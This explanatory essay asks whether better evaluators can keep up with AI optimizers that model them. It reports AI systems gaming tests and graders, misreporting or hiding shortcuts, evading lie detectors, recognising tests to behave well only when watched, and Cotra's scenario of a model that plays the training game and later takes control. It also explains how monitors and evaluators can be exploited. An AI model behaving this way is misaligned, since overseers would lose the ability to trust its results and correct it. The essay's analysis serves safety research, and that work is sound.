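# Can better evaluators keep pace with an optimizer that models them?

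## Evaluators, optimizers and what it means to model an evaluator

Developers train and test AI systems largely by scoring their output. An evaluator is whatever does the scoring, such as a human rater, a model that predicts human ratings, a suite of software tests, a monitor that watches the system at work, or a combination of these. An optimizer is the system, alone or together with its training process, that produces output the evaluator scores highly. A system models its evaluator when it represents how the evaluator works, what the evaluator rewards or when the evaluator is watching, and that representation guides what the system does. Some researchers argue that better evaluators cannot solve this problem, because each improvement only changes what a system must do to look good. Whether they are right depends partly on what any evaluator could check in principle and partly on how current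 systems behave.

### Training on scores

Most of the research concerns large language models, which produce text or code one fragment at a time. Developers first train such a model to predict existing text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts a task many times, the evaluator scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever happened in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The designers' wishes affect the parameters at this stage only through the score.

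*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys several sources of these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Training then maximises the reward model's average score, minus a penalty that grows as the system's answers drift from those of a frozen earlier copy. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge. For mathematics and programming, they often use automatic checks of whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests.

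Each of these scores is a proxy for what the designers want. V(x, y) is the value they would place on answer y to request x if they could see everything relevant, and S(x, y) is the score. Training acts on S, and Wang and colleagues call the difference V − S the proxy gap. The gap exists because an evaluator compresses, mapping many different answers to the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore earn the same mark. Gaming, which much of the literature calls "reward hacking", means getting a high score in a way the evaluator's designers did not intend.

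There can be more than one gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates the correctness of an answer, the rating a person gives it under time pressure, and the cheaper automatic score that training uses in place of that person. In its programming experiment, each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the student reviewers wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

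That figure calls for caution because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut off about 35% of the programming prompts before the model saw them. They also repaired the faults in a reading-comprehension experiment from the same study, re-ran it, and found that training made the model much more accurate. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that these results show much about how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive. The distinction between correctness, human rating and training score still holds, but the reported size of the effect is probably unreliable.

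Reviews by professional programmers give better evidence that test scores leave something out. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 pull requests (proposed code changes, or PRs) by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Their reasons ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the reported problem. The adjustment matters because human review is also a noisy proxy. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR also gave the models no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor could, so the result is evidence of what test scores omit rather than of what the models can't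 do.

Some of the gap has more ordinary causes. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) audited training tasks built from public code repositories and found instructions of only a few words, instructions that pointed to private chat discussions, and tests that treated a typo as the expected output. Such tests can fail a correct change as well as pass a wrong one, and the model learns from both mistakes.

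### A coding system and its reviewer

Suppose a company uses a coding system that proposes changes to the company's software. A test suite runs on each change, then a reviewer reads the change and approves or rejects it. Approval counts as a success in training. The arrangement is close to real practice: Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. (OpenAI keeps its training checks separate from the reviewer its engineers use, because a training check can afford false alarms and a reviewer that raises too many of them loses its users. In the example one evaluator does both jobs.)

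The task is a billing program that crashes for customers who signed up on 29 February.

When the coding system succeeds honestly, it traces the crash to the line that computes the yearly renewal date and adds a rule for years without a 29 February. The tests pass, the reviewer approves, and the customers get correct invoices, so the system scores well by doing what its designers wanted.

Now suppose that in some attempts the system instead wraps the failing line in code that catches the error and continues. The program no longer crashes, but the invoice is missing. No test checks for the invoice and the change reads well, so the reviewer approves it. Training makes the pattern more likely, and after some thousands of tasks the system habitually suppresses errors. The pattern spread because it scored well, which is blind selection and does not require the system to represent the reviewer.

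In a deliberate exploitation, the system has learned that the reviewer reads only the changed lines and that the tests always try the same three dates. It writes code that works for those dates and puts the shortcut in a helper function whose faults show only in files the reviewer will not open. If it had expected the reviewer to open those files, it would have written something else. This dependence on its expectations distinguishes the case from the habit of suppressing errors. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader (the paper's word for the evaluator) rewards.

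A change that suppresses errors could come from habit or from reasoning about the reviewer, and someone who reads only the finished code may not be able to tell which.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real, harmless case of blind selection. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality on request. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for that personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the setting. An unnoticed bias toward goblins in the reward is enough to explain all of this.

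Other real cases are harder to classify. The Qwen Team separate wrong changes that pass because the tests are weak from cases in which a model actively exploits leaked information, for instance by finding the original fix on the internet. Their coding model retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of training attempts, and those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% overall. This is plainly gaming, but looking up the answer helps whether or not the model has any picture of its evaluator, so active exploitation is weaker evidence of evaluator modelling than it first appears. A transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked by hand is stronger evidence. In it, a version of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training added irrelevant text-processing code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it.

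### What a system may know about its evaluator

"Know" here means only that the system carries the information and that its behaviour depends on it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, using the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode, which can be explained without attributing desires to the car.

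A system may know the rule the evaluator uses to assign a score. The o3 version that read the grading file had unusually complete knowledge of this rule. In the billing example, the system would know that the tests compare renewal dates with a stored list.

The optimizer may know which wrong outputs the evaluator accepts or which right ones it rejects. Knowing the evaluator's rule is not enough for this. A coding system can know that the tests compare dates with a list without knowing which dates the list leaves out. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that a model sought this kind of knowledge on a coding task it could not complete as specified. The model had found a way around the requirements, and in its written reasoning it considered whether hidden tests would catch the workaround.

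An optimizer may also know whether the evaluator is present. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish a system's general understanding of its training, testing and use from its ability to tell which of these is happening now. For example, a coding system could know that reviewers skip configuration files but be unable to tell whether anyone will review today's change.

Such beliefs can also be false, in whole or in part. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that correctly concludes it is in a safety test, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction, when the designers wanted it to refuse a dangerous one. Their term "metagaming" covers all reasoning, accurate or not, about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Evaluator modelling is slightly wider because it also includes reasoning that affects what a system does without being put into words.

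An optimizer can game an evaluator without any of this knowledge. Farmers who pull up whatever looks like a weed have, over generations, bred weeds that look like crops. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human approval, which learned to look as if it had grasped an object. In another of their examples, researchers tried to keep the replication rates of digital organisms low by checking them in particular test episodes, and the population evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. The organisms' behaviour depended on whether the evaluator was present, though none of them reasoned about it, so the line between blind selection and modelling an evaluator is not perfectly sharp.

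Still, a good deal changes when a system models its evaluator. Under blind selection, an error in the evaluator is harmless until some attempt happens to exploit it and earns a reward, and once the designers fix the error, the trick stops earning rewards. A system that models the evaluator can work out a trick it has never tried. It can also change its behaviour as soon as it learns that the evaluator has changed, without waiting for new rewards.

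Passing a test is also weaker evidence of alignment if the system can recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, starting from even odds that the assistant is misaligned (that it would prefer to insert security holes). If a misaligned assistant inserted a hole in 1% of tasks at random, it would pass every test with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, and a clean record would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the assistant inserts holes at the same rate whether or not it is being tested. A misaligned assistant that recognises every test and behaves well in it is as certain to pass as an aligned one, so 1,000 clean results leave the odds even, and more tests of the same kind would not change them.

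### Improving the evaluator

Designers can improve an evaluator in several ways.

- They can make it more accurate on the outputs it already judges, as the Qwen Team did by having an AI agent discard training tasks whose tests did not match their instructions.
- They can widen its coverage, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did by taking real conversations with an older model and having a new one write the next reply.
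- They can give the judge more help, whether tools and information (the OpenAI reviewer caught more serious problems, with fewer false alarms, once it could search the whole codebase and run code) or a debate between AI systems that point out each other's mistakes.
- They can make it unpredictable, as in the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), which holds back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the coding system that held-back cases exist.
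- They can retrain it repeatedly on whatever gaming the latest version of the system has produced.

These measures affect different things that an optimizer can know about its evaluator. Improving accuracy and coverage leaves fewer errors to know about, while choosing tests at random does not remove the errors but hides where they are. Replaying real conversations brings in situations that no test author thought of and makes the test hard to recognise. Replay also has limits. For one form of gaming, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2.

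Any item on the list except the last can be a fixed improvement, meaning a change that designers make once and leave in place while the optimizer adapts to it. In an example from *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team prepared for training by removing later commits from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cutting off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Afterwards, attempts that searched the project's history or tampered with the tests passed less often than average. Attempts that retrieved a solution from elsewhere still passed more often than average, as the figures above show.

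The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious attempts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the recurring ones were added to the monitor's list for the next stretch. Across three sets of test problems, a model trained without the monitor passed by a shortcut in 28.57% of attempts and passed cleanly in 40.22%. For a model trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. These differences are large, but the monitor itself determined what counted as a shortcut, so any trick it failed to recognise was counted as a clean pass. The comparison is also between an updated monitor and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates helped. A monitor that was never updated might have done nearly as well or much worse.

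Suppose an evaluator makes some errors, and an optimizer represents the evaluator's rule, errors or presence and acts on that representation. The question is whether designers can improve the evaluator, either once or continually, so that a high score remains good evidence that they got what they wanted as the optimizer grows more capable.

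## The argument that each improvement only changes the game

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in detail that the ordinary ways of improving an evaluator would not be enough. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgment. By the end of training, Alex can do the work of a research scientist and understands how its training works, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

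She argues that training would push Alex towards "playing the training game". Alex would make its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers, and would knowingly go against their intentions wherever that earned more reward. Much of the time good work earns the most reward, but reward and the researchers' intentions conflict where the raters are wrong and Alex knows it.

Suppose the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward for denying or softening this than for reporting it plainly. The Church could improve its evaluator by letting only the brightest scholars give the rewards. They would catch some lies that ordinary clergy would miss, but they would also believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, so Alex would now get the most reward by telling them what they already believe. Making Alex justify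 its claims wouldn't help either if the raters let scripture and papal declarations settle any dispute, because Alex would learn to argue from scripture.

In the essay's *Appendices*, also published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra applies the same reasoning to other measures. Magma could have sixth-graders judge how honestly Alex deals with third-graders, then have ninth-graders judge how it deals with sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to always expect a better-informed judge. Cotra thinks this would stop some deception. But Alex would know that the series has to end with the best-informed people Magma can employ, and it could behave as if those people were always judging. Magma could also penalise misconduct that it discovers only later. This would give Alex a reason to avoid misconduct that people might eventually discover, but not misconduct that they never would.

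Each of these measures changes what earns the most reward, but training still favours whatever earns the most. Cotra writes that they would "change the nature of the game Alex plays".

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related claim the same year in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a detector looks for bad intentions in a system's internal workings. Training the system against that detector, he writes, means partly optimizing for better thoughts and "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". This can happen even if the system doesn't know the detector exists, because training makes thoughts that set it off rarer, while thoughts that don't set it off survive whether they are good or bad. He doesn't specify here how much the training produces better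 thoughts and how much it produces hidden bad ones.

### The premises

Cotra does not number her premises, but the argument needs five.

1. Training selects conduct for its score.
2. The system can predict where the score and the designers' intentions come apart.
3. Every feasible improvement to the evaluator leaves some such cases.
4. Exploiting those cases pays more than honest work.
5. The improvement does not change what training selects for.

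If all five hold, some form of gaming still scores higher than honesty after any feasible improvement, and training still favours it.

Suppose an evaluator marks 10,000 answers, one point each, and in 500 cases it rejects the honest answer and accepts a false one. A system that always answers honestly scores 9,500. A system that models the evaluator perfectly gives the false answer in those 500 cases and the honest answer in the rest, so it scores 10,000. If the designers improve the evaluator so that it errs in only 50 cases, the honest system scores 9,950 and the modeller still scores 10,000, now with 50 false answers instead of 500. The modeller's advantage falls from 500 points to 50, and it would disappear only if the evaluator made no errors.

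### Hard cases for each premise

Reinforcement learning selects behavior for its score, more or less by definition, but it is less certain that training ends up producing the highest-scoring behavior. People who learned not to steal as children, when adults easily caught them, mostly don't steal later, even when they could get away with it. A model might likewise learn not to trick its evaluators early in training, while its attempts are clumsy, and keep that aversion once it is able to succeed. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also points out that the comparison with a child is poor, because a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before the rewards begin.

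Her reply leaves a gap, because training can only reinforce a trick that the model sometimes tries, and a model with a strong enough aversion to the trick would never try it. Cotra says her views would change a lot if experiments showed that researchers could correctly predict, in many different areas, a particular way in which training falls short of producing the highest-scoring behavior. For example, they might predict that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead.

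An optimizer can predict an evaluator's errors only if they follow a pattern. If raters rejected 5% of honest answers at random, modelling them would gain nothing. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky claims that the errors of human raters are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Current models reason about how their evaluators work, which OpenAI expects to be useful for many different goals, but they can get it wrong. Cotra describes an example from July 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. A group of OpenAI agents, most of them facing tasks with no honest solution, found a cheat within hours that would have worked. They then spent days trying to get round a check that their evaluator did not contain.

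The result can change if the modeller makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises 80% of the evaluator's errors, but also sees an error in 1% of the cases where there is none, and gives a false answer there too. Against the original evaluator it gains 400 points and loses 95, so it still scores well above an honest model. Against the improved evaluator it gains 40 and loses about 100, so it scores below the honest model. To score higher, it would have to get its false alarms below about 0.4%. The perfect modeller scores 10,000 both times only because the example assumes that its knowledge of the evaluator keeps up with every improvement. Cotra similarly grants that if Magma used such varied raters and situations that Alex was often unsure who was judging, Alex might well manipulate less. She adds that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

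Mathematics is a difficult case for the premise that every feasible improvement leaves something to exploit. If a system must supply a proof that a program can check line by line, there is no obvious way to get a false theorem accepted. Cotra agrees that demanding justification would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive. She has doubts about fields such as policy, economics and parts of biology, where people can read the same evidence in several ways. Her essay's main argument also leaves out advanced forms of debate and similar methods meant to help human supervision keep up with AI, though she notes that there was no strong evidence that they could do so. She therefore defends the claim that the familiar improvements leave gaps. The premise as numbered above is stronger, and a list of measures that fall short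 cannot establish it.

Recent practice fits her weaker version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce gaming, but no method that reliably ends it. When developers block one exploit, AI agents often look for another.

On an easy task, an honest answer already gets full marks, so a model gains nothing by gaming the evaluator except perhaps some saved effort. We would therefore expect more gaming on hard tasks, and Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes began to cheat on harder versions.

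Designers can also make gaming risky by staging opportunities to cheat and penalising models that take them. If a real exploit gains one point and a staged one loses nine, exploiting loses points on average once more than one in ten apparent opportunities is staged. This works only while the model can't tell staged opportunities from real ones. Cotra responds that a model doing original research will come to know things no human knows. If it finds a security flaw it can recognise only through such knowledge, it can be fairly sure nobody planted the flaw as a test.

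Better raters, broader tests and later penalties all leave training selecting for score. Inoculation prompting is a harder case for the fifth premise, because it can change what a model learns while training still selects for the same score. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the evaluator is allowed. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to exploit the evaluator without this instruction also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. With the instruction, the evaluator stays the same and exploiting it still earns reward, but the model has permission to do it. Rogero reports that this limits the spread to other misconduct better than ordinary training on human feedback did, though it has known gaps and researchers poorly understand why it works.

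Some measures aim to change what training selects for. In the Cold Takes appendices, Cotra suggests that raters could reward honest procedure regardless of the result, or that researchers could learn to select models for their motives instead of their behaviour. But a judge of procedure or motives is also an evaluator, so Yudkowsky's point about detectors applies to it.

### Three conclusions that people run together

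The claim that each improvement only changes the game could mean that gaming never vanishes, that its harm does not shrink, or that its harm grows. The five premises support only the first of these, and only for a system that predicts its evaluator well enough to do better by gaming than by being honest.

In the example, the harm does shrink, because the perfect modeller lies 50 times instead of 500. If every lie does the same damage, the total falls by 90%. It would fall by less if the remaining errors were the worst ones. If each of the 450 repaired errors did one unit of damage and each of the other 50 did a hundred, the repair would reduce the total from 5,450 to 5,000, or by about 8%.

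The harm stays undiminished only under a further assumption, such as that one exploit can replace another. A coding system that can look up the answer in any of ten places may cheat just as often after designers block nine of them. The 10,000-case example rules this out by treating every error as a separate case. Real evaluators probably have both replaceable and separate exploits, and the premises don't establish the proportions.

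Cotra herself expects the familiar measures to remove the great majority of safety problems that don't involve an AI takeover, such as prejudiced speech, encouraging self-harm or accidentally deleting a company's code. She also expects Alex to do little direct harm by playing the training game in the laboratory. It would tell people what they want to hear and put its effort where they will notice it, much as employees, advertisers and politicians already do.

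She expects harm to grow because of what happens afterwards. Because Alex looks safe, Magma releases a great many copies, which speed up research until people can no longer follow the details of what the copies are doing. At that point, taking control may earn Alex the most reward or best serve whatever other goals it has acquired. If Magma catches and penalises a premature attempt, Alex may mainly learn to wait for a better opportunity.

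This part of the argument needs assumptions beyond the five premises. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to show what the problem looks like without special effort, not because she believed them. Even given all three, she writes that she is not confident her claim is right.

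*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a formal model in which some distortion always remains but wider evaluation reduces the loss. Its claims that the harm grows either rely on extra assumptions or are conjectures. In current systems, Rogero finds that gaming has become more sophisticated as models have improved, but the studies in the survey have conflicting results on whether more capable models do it more often.

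### Whether a system finds the exploit

An evaluator can have an exploit that a particular system never finds. When Cotra says that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means that Alex would earn more reward that way. She treats whether training would discover this as a separate question, though she believes it would. Even a system that looks for an exploit may fail to find one. Rogero describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

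In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a more controlled test that also bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim. They used AI models to write about 65,000 scenarios, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. In one, a company's chief financial officer asks an AI-powered app whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

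The researchers trained a detector to recognise lies from a language model's internal activity. They then simulated raters who valued a truthful answer at 1, a detected lie at −1, and an undetected lie at 2. An undetected lie was therefore worth more than the truth, however good the detector was. They trained a reward model on the raters' choices and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

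The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of the lies in the data, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. Even against the weaker detector, indiscriminate lying would have earned a reward of only about 0.3 per answer, compared with 1 for the truth, so the model must have learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector missed. Almost all its answers fell below that detector's alarm threshold. Many still looked more suspicious to the detector than true answers did, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

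So every run contained an exploit, but training found it reliably in only some of them. Cundy and Gleave suggest that when the detector was accurate, the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. When they used a more powerful reward model, the language model generally lied more.

The training method mattered too. When the researchers trained the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, it lied in under 25% of its answers at realistic levels of detection. They also varied the penalty for drifting away from an earlier, honest version of the model. With a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a very weak penalty, the model mostly told undetected lies, and in the extreme case every answer followed the same template, which began by saying that the model was responding with caution.

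These results show that Yudkowsky's "partially" can cover almost any mixture, since training against a detector can produce a mostly honest model or a mostly dishonest one, depending on choices that developers control. The results are weaker evidence against Cotra, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and found the evasive lies by trial and error during training. Alex could work out such a lie from what it knows about its raters and might need very few attempts. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples of a successful lie, and note that developers of reasoning models increasingly weaken the penalty that helped keep the small model honest. But lie detectors of this kind also become more accurate on larger models, and the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

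## What would count as keeping pace

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, some lies still earned more reward than the truth even when the lie detector was accurate, yet the model trained against it rarely lied. The detector failed if keeping pace means leaving nothing to exploit, but it did fairly well if keeping pace means that the model mostly tells the truth.

### Three standards

The strictest standard is that the evaluator has no exploitable errors, so the optimizer cannot get a high score for anything the designers would not want. Research on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, defines this standard exactly. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, call a verifier sound if no prover can trick it into accepting a false claim, and complete if some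 prover can always convince it of a true one. Many definitions of soundness allow a small, stated probability of error. A useful evaluator needs both properties, since one that rejects everything is still sound. Learned evaluators rarely meet this standard. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to write and check solutions to school mathematics problems, and required only that the verifier rarely accept wrong solutions found by a limited adversarial search.

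A weaker standard is that honest work is the system's best response, meaning the strategy that earns it the most reward given how the evaluator works. The evaluator can still make errors, as long as trying to exploit them loses the system more reward than it gains on average. Economists call a payment scheme incentive compatible when it is in the worker's interest to choose what the employer wants.

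Designers can also settle for keeping their loss, the difference in value between the work they wanted and the work they got, below a stated bound. Safety rules for other technologies often take this form. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites the American limit for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

An evaluator can have exploitable errors and still meet either of the weaker standards. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the improved evaluator had 50 errors left, and a system that knew them would do best to lie in those cases. The loss was therefore 0.5% of the answers, which would satisfy a bound of 1%.

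*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, describes a case that meets the best-response standard. A worker's output equals effort plus luck, where luck is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The employer pays a fixed wage if output is at least the ideal level of effort, and punishes the worker otherwise. A worker who falls short of the ideal by 0.1 is caught only one time in ten, but if the punishment is severe enough, the ideal effort is still the worker's best choice.

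### How sure a system must be

Suppose a system gains 1 more from a successful exploit than from honest work, and incurs a penalty of s if an attempt is caught. If the system is right with probability p that it has found an error, an attempt gains p − (1 − p)s on average. This is positive only if p is above s/(1 + s). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 95% for a penalty of 20.

The imperfect modeller in the 10,000-answer example lost one point whenever it predicted an error that wasn't there, so s was 1. Gaming gained points against the original evaluator, where 81% of the modeller's attempts were right, but lost points against the improved one, where only 29% were. The designers could also have made gaming lose points by raising the penalty to 20, without repairing any errors. The modeller's 95 mistakes against the original evaluator would then have lost it 1,900 points,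 far more than the 400 it gained. Random audits rely on the same calculation, since they make success less certain.

No penalty deters a system that is certain it has found an error, because p is then 1. Penalties also fall on honest work that the evaluator mistakes for gaming. If 5% of honest work is penalized this way, honest work loses 0.05s on average, and the threshold drops to 0.95s/(1 + s). With a penalty of 20, the threshold is about 90%, and no penalty can raise it above 95%. Holmström's severe punishment works because a worker who makes the ideal effort is sure to avoid it.

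Meeting the best-response standard does not guarantee good behaviour. A coding system that has learned to suppress errors may keep doing so after it no longer earns reward for it, at least until further training removes the habit.

### Limiting the damage

Kovařík and colleagues show how an evaluator can limit the damage even when honesty is not the best response. In one version of their coding-assistant example, the assistant can't tell tests from real use and remembers nothing between tasks, so it can only choose how often to insert a security hole. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant if it finds no hole, and then uses it 10,000 times.

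A misaligned assistant that wants as many holes as possible in real use does best by inserting one in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and inserts about 10 holes if it passes, so it inserts fewer than 4 on average. Doubling the number of tests would roughly halve that average.

This ceiling no longer applies if the assistant can sometimes distinguish real use from a test with certainty. If it could do so on 1% of real tasks, it could insert about 100 holes in those tasks and behave perfectly on all others, however many tests the company ran.

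*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) limits how much training can change an evaluator's average error (score minus true value), regardless of what the system knows. The change is at most M√(d/2), where M is the width of the range that contains the evaluator's error on any single answer. The term d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained system's answers and those of an earlier version, which is zero when the two behave identically. If scores and true values both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.2.

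The bound soon becomes too loose to help. Just picking the highest-scoring of four answers can produce a divergence of 0.64, and the bound then allows a change of more than 1.

Other researchers derive guarantees from data. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal techniques, which set thresholds from past errors, to oversee deployed AI agents. Wahi warns that similar guarantees for AI judges, if calibrated on ordinary outputs, may not hold for outputs that an optimizer has searched for.

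### Who commits first

All of this depends on who must fix a strategy first and who may adapt after seeing it. Game theorists call the first player the leader and the second the follower. An evaluator that is improved and then held fixed is therefore the leader.

The order can change if the evaluator changes too. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that it depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can design their emails to get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has reacted. The faster player can settle on a best response between the slower player's moves, so the slower player leads. (Debate can also reverse the order, by making an AI system commit to its claims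 before an opponent chooses which to attack.)

By this test, the Qwen Team's monitor was still closer to a leader than a follower, because it got new rules only between stretches of training, while the model's parameters changed throughout. A system that models its evaluator may adapt even faster.

Moving first need not put an evaluator at a disadvantage. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of a game between a prover and a verifier, varying who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the game's equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier could use any information against it.

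In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers also froze verifiers and optimized messages directly to convince them, and the checking still worked.

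The theorem assumes that at least one rule the verifier could adopt is sound and complete. An evaluator with such a rule loses nothing by committing to it. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for written solutions, but only for a prover that could be any function, and they note that real language models do not fit this assumption. Cotra's argument is about tasks for which nobody has such a rule, so the optimizer can look for whatever the evaluator missed.

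### When the evaluator scores only part of the work

Economists have long studied jobs that an employer can only partly measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Rewarding one duty draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of some duties exist. Holmstrom had met a related problem as a young planner at the Finnish company Ahlstrom, where factory managers wanted to know which numbers to feed into his planning model to get the investment they wanted for their own factories.

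Wang and Huang apply this theory to AI. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluator covers fewer of them than there are, that the system responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. (A fifth assumption, about tools, comes in later.)

Suppose the work has N dimensions of quality and the evaluator scores K of them. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and total effort cannot exceed a budget B. The designers value each unit of quality on dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluator rewards each scored dimension at rᵢ. The system behaves as if it were maximising the total quality under these effective weights:

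- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored dimension

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score drives the system's behaviour. The rest comes from the designers' goals, which Wang and Huang assume the system has partly internalized.

The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for every unscored dimension and larger for every scored one. The system therefore puts relatively too much effort into what the evaluator scores, and the true value of its work falls below the best it could achieve. This distortion persists as long as K is below N, provided the evaluator scores at least one dimension. It can persist even when K equals N if the rewards are out of proportion to the true weights.

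For example, suppose a system has 3 units of effort to divide among three equally valuable dimensions, and effort e on a dimension produces quality 2√e. If λ = 0.5 and the reward weights are 1, a scored dimension has an effective weight of 1 and an unscored one has 0.5. With this quality function, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

| Dimensions scored | Effort on each scored dimension | Effort on each unscored dimension | True value |
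|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 5.77 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 6 |

Scoring a second dimension raises the true value from 5.66 to 5.77, against an ideal of 6. As critics of such fixes say, it also shifts neglect to the dimension that remains unscored, where effort falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The designers still gain overall, but they might not if the neglected dimension were security and a small shortfall could ruin everything, a risk that a sum like this does not represent.

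When nothing is scored, the value is also 6. All three effective weights shrink equally, and the system spends its whole budget on goals it has internalized. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly note that a worker who shares the employer's objective needs no incentives. This result doesn't apply well to a system that gets all its goals from the score, because without a score it would have no reason to do the work.

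The example also holds λ fixed while the evaluator improves. If scoring the second dimension also made the system more score-driven, and λ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the true value would stay at 5.66 despite the better evaluator. At λ = 0.9, it would fall to 5.13. Training that helped the system internalize the designers' goals would have the opposite effect. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but this is hard if the system suspects someone is always watching.

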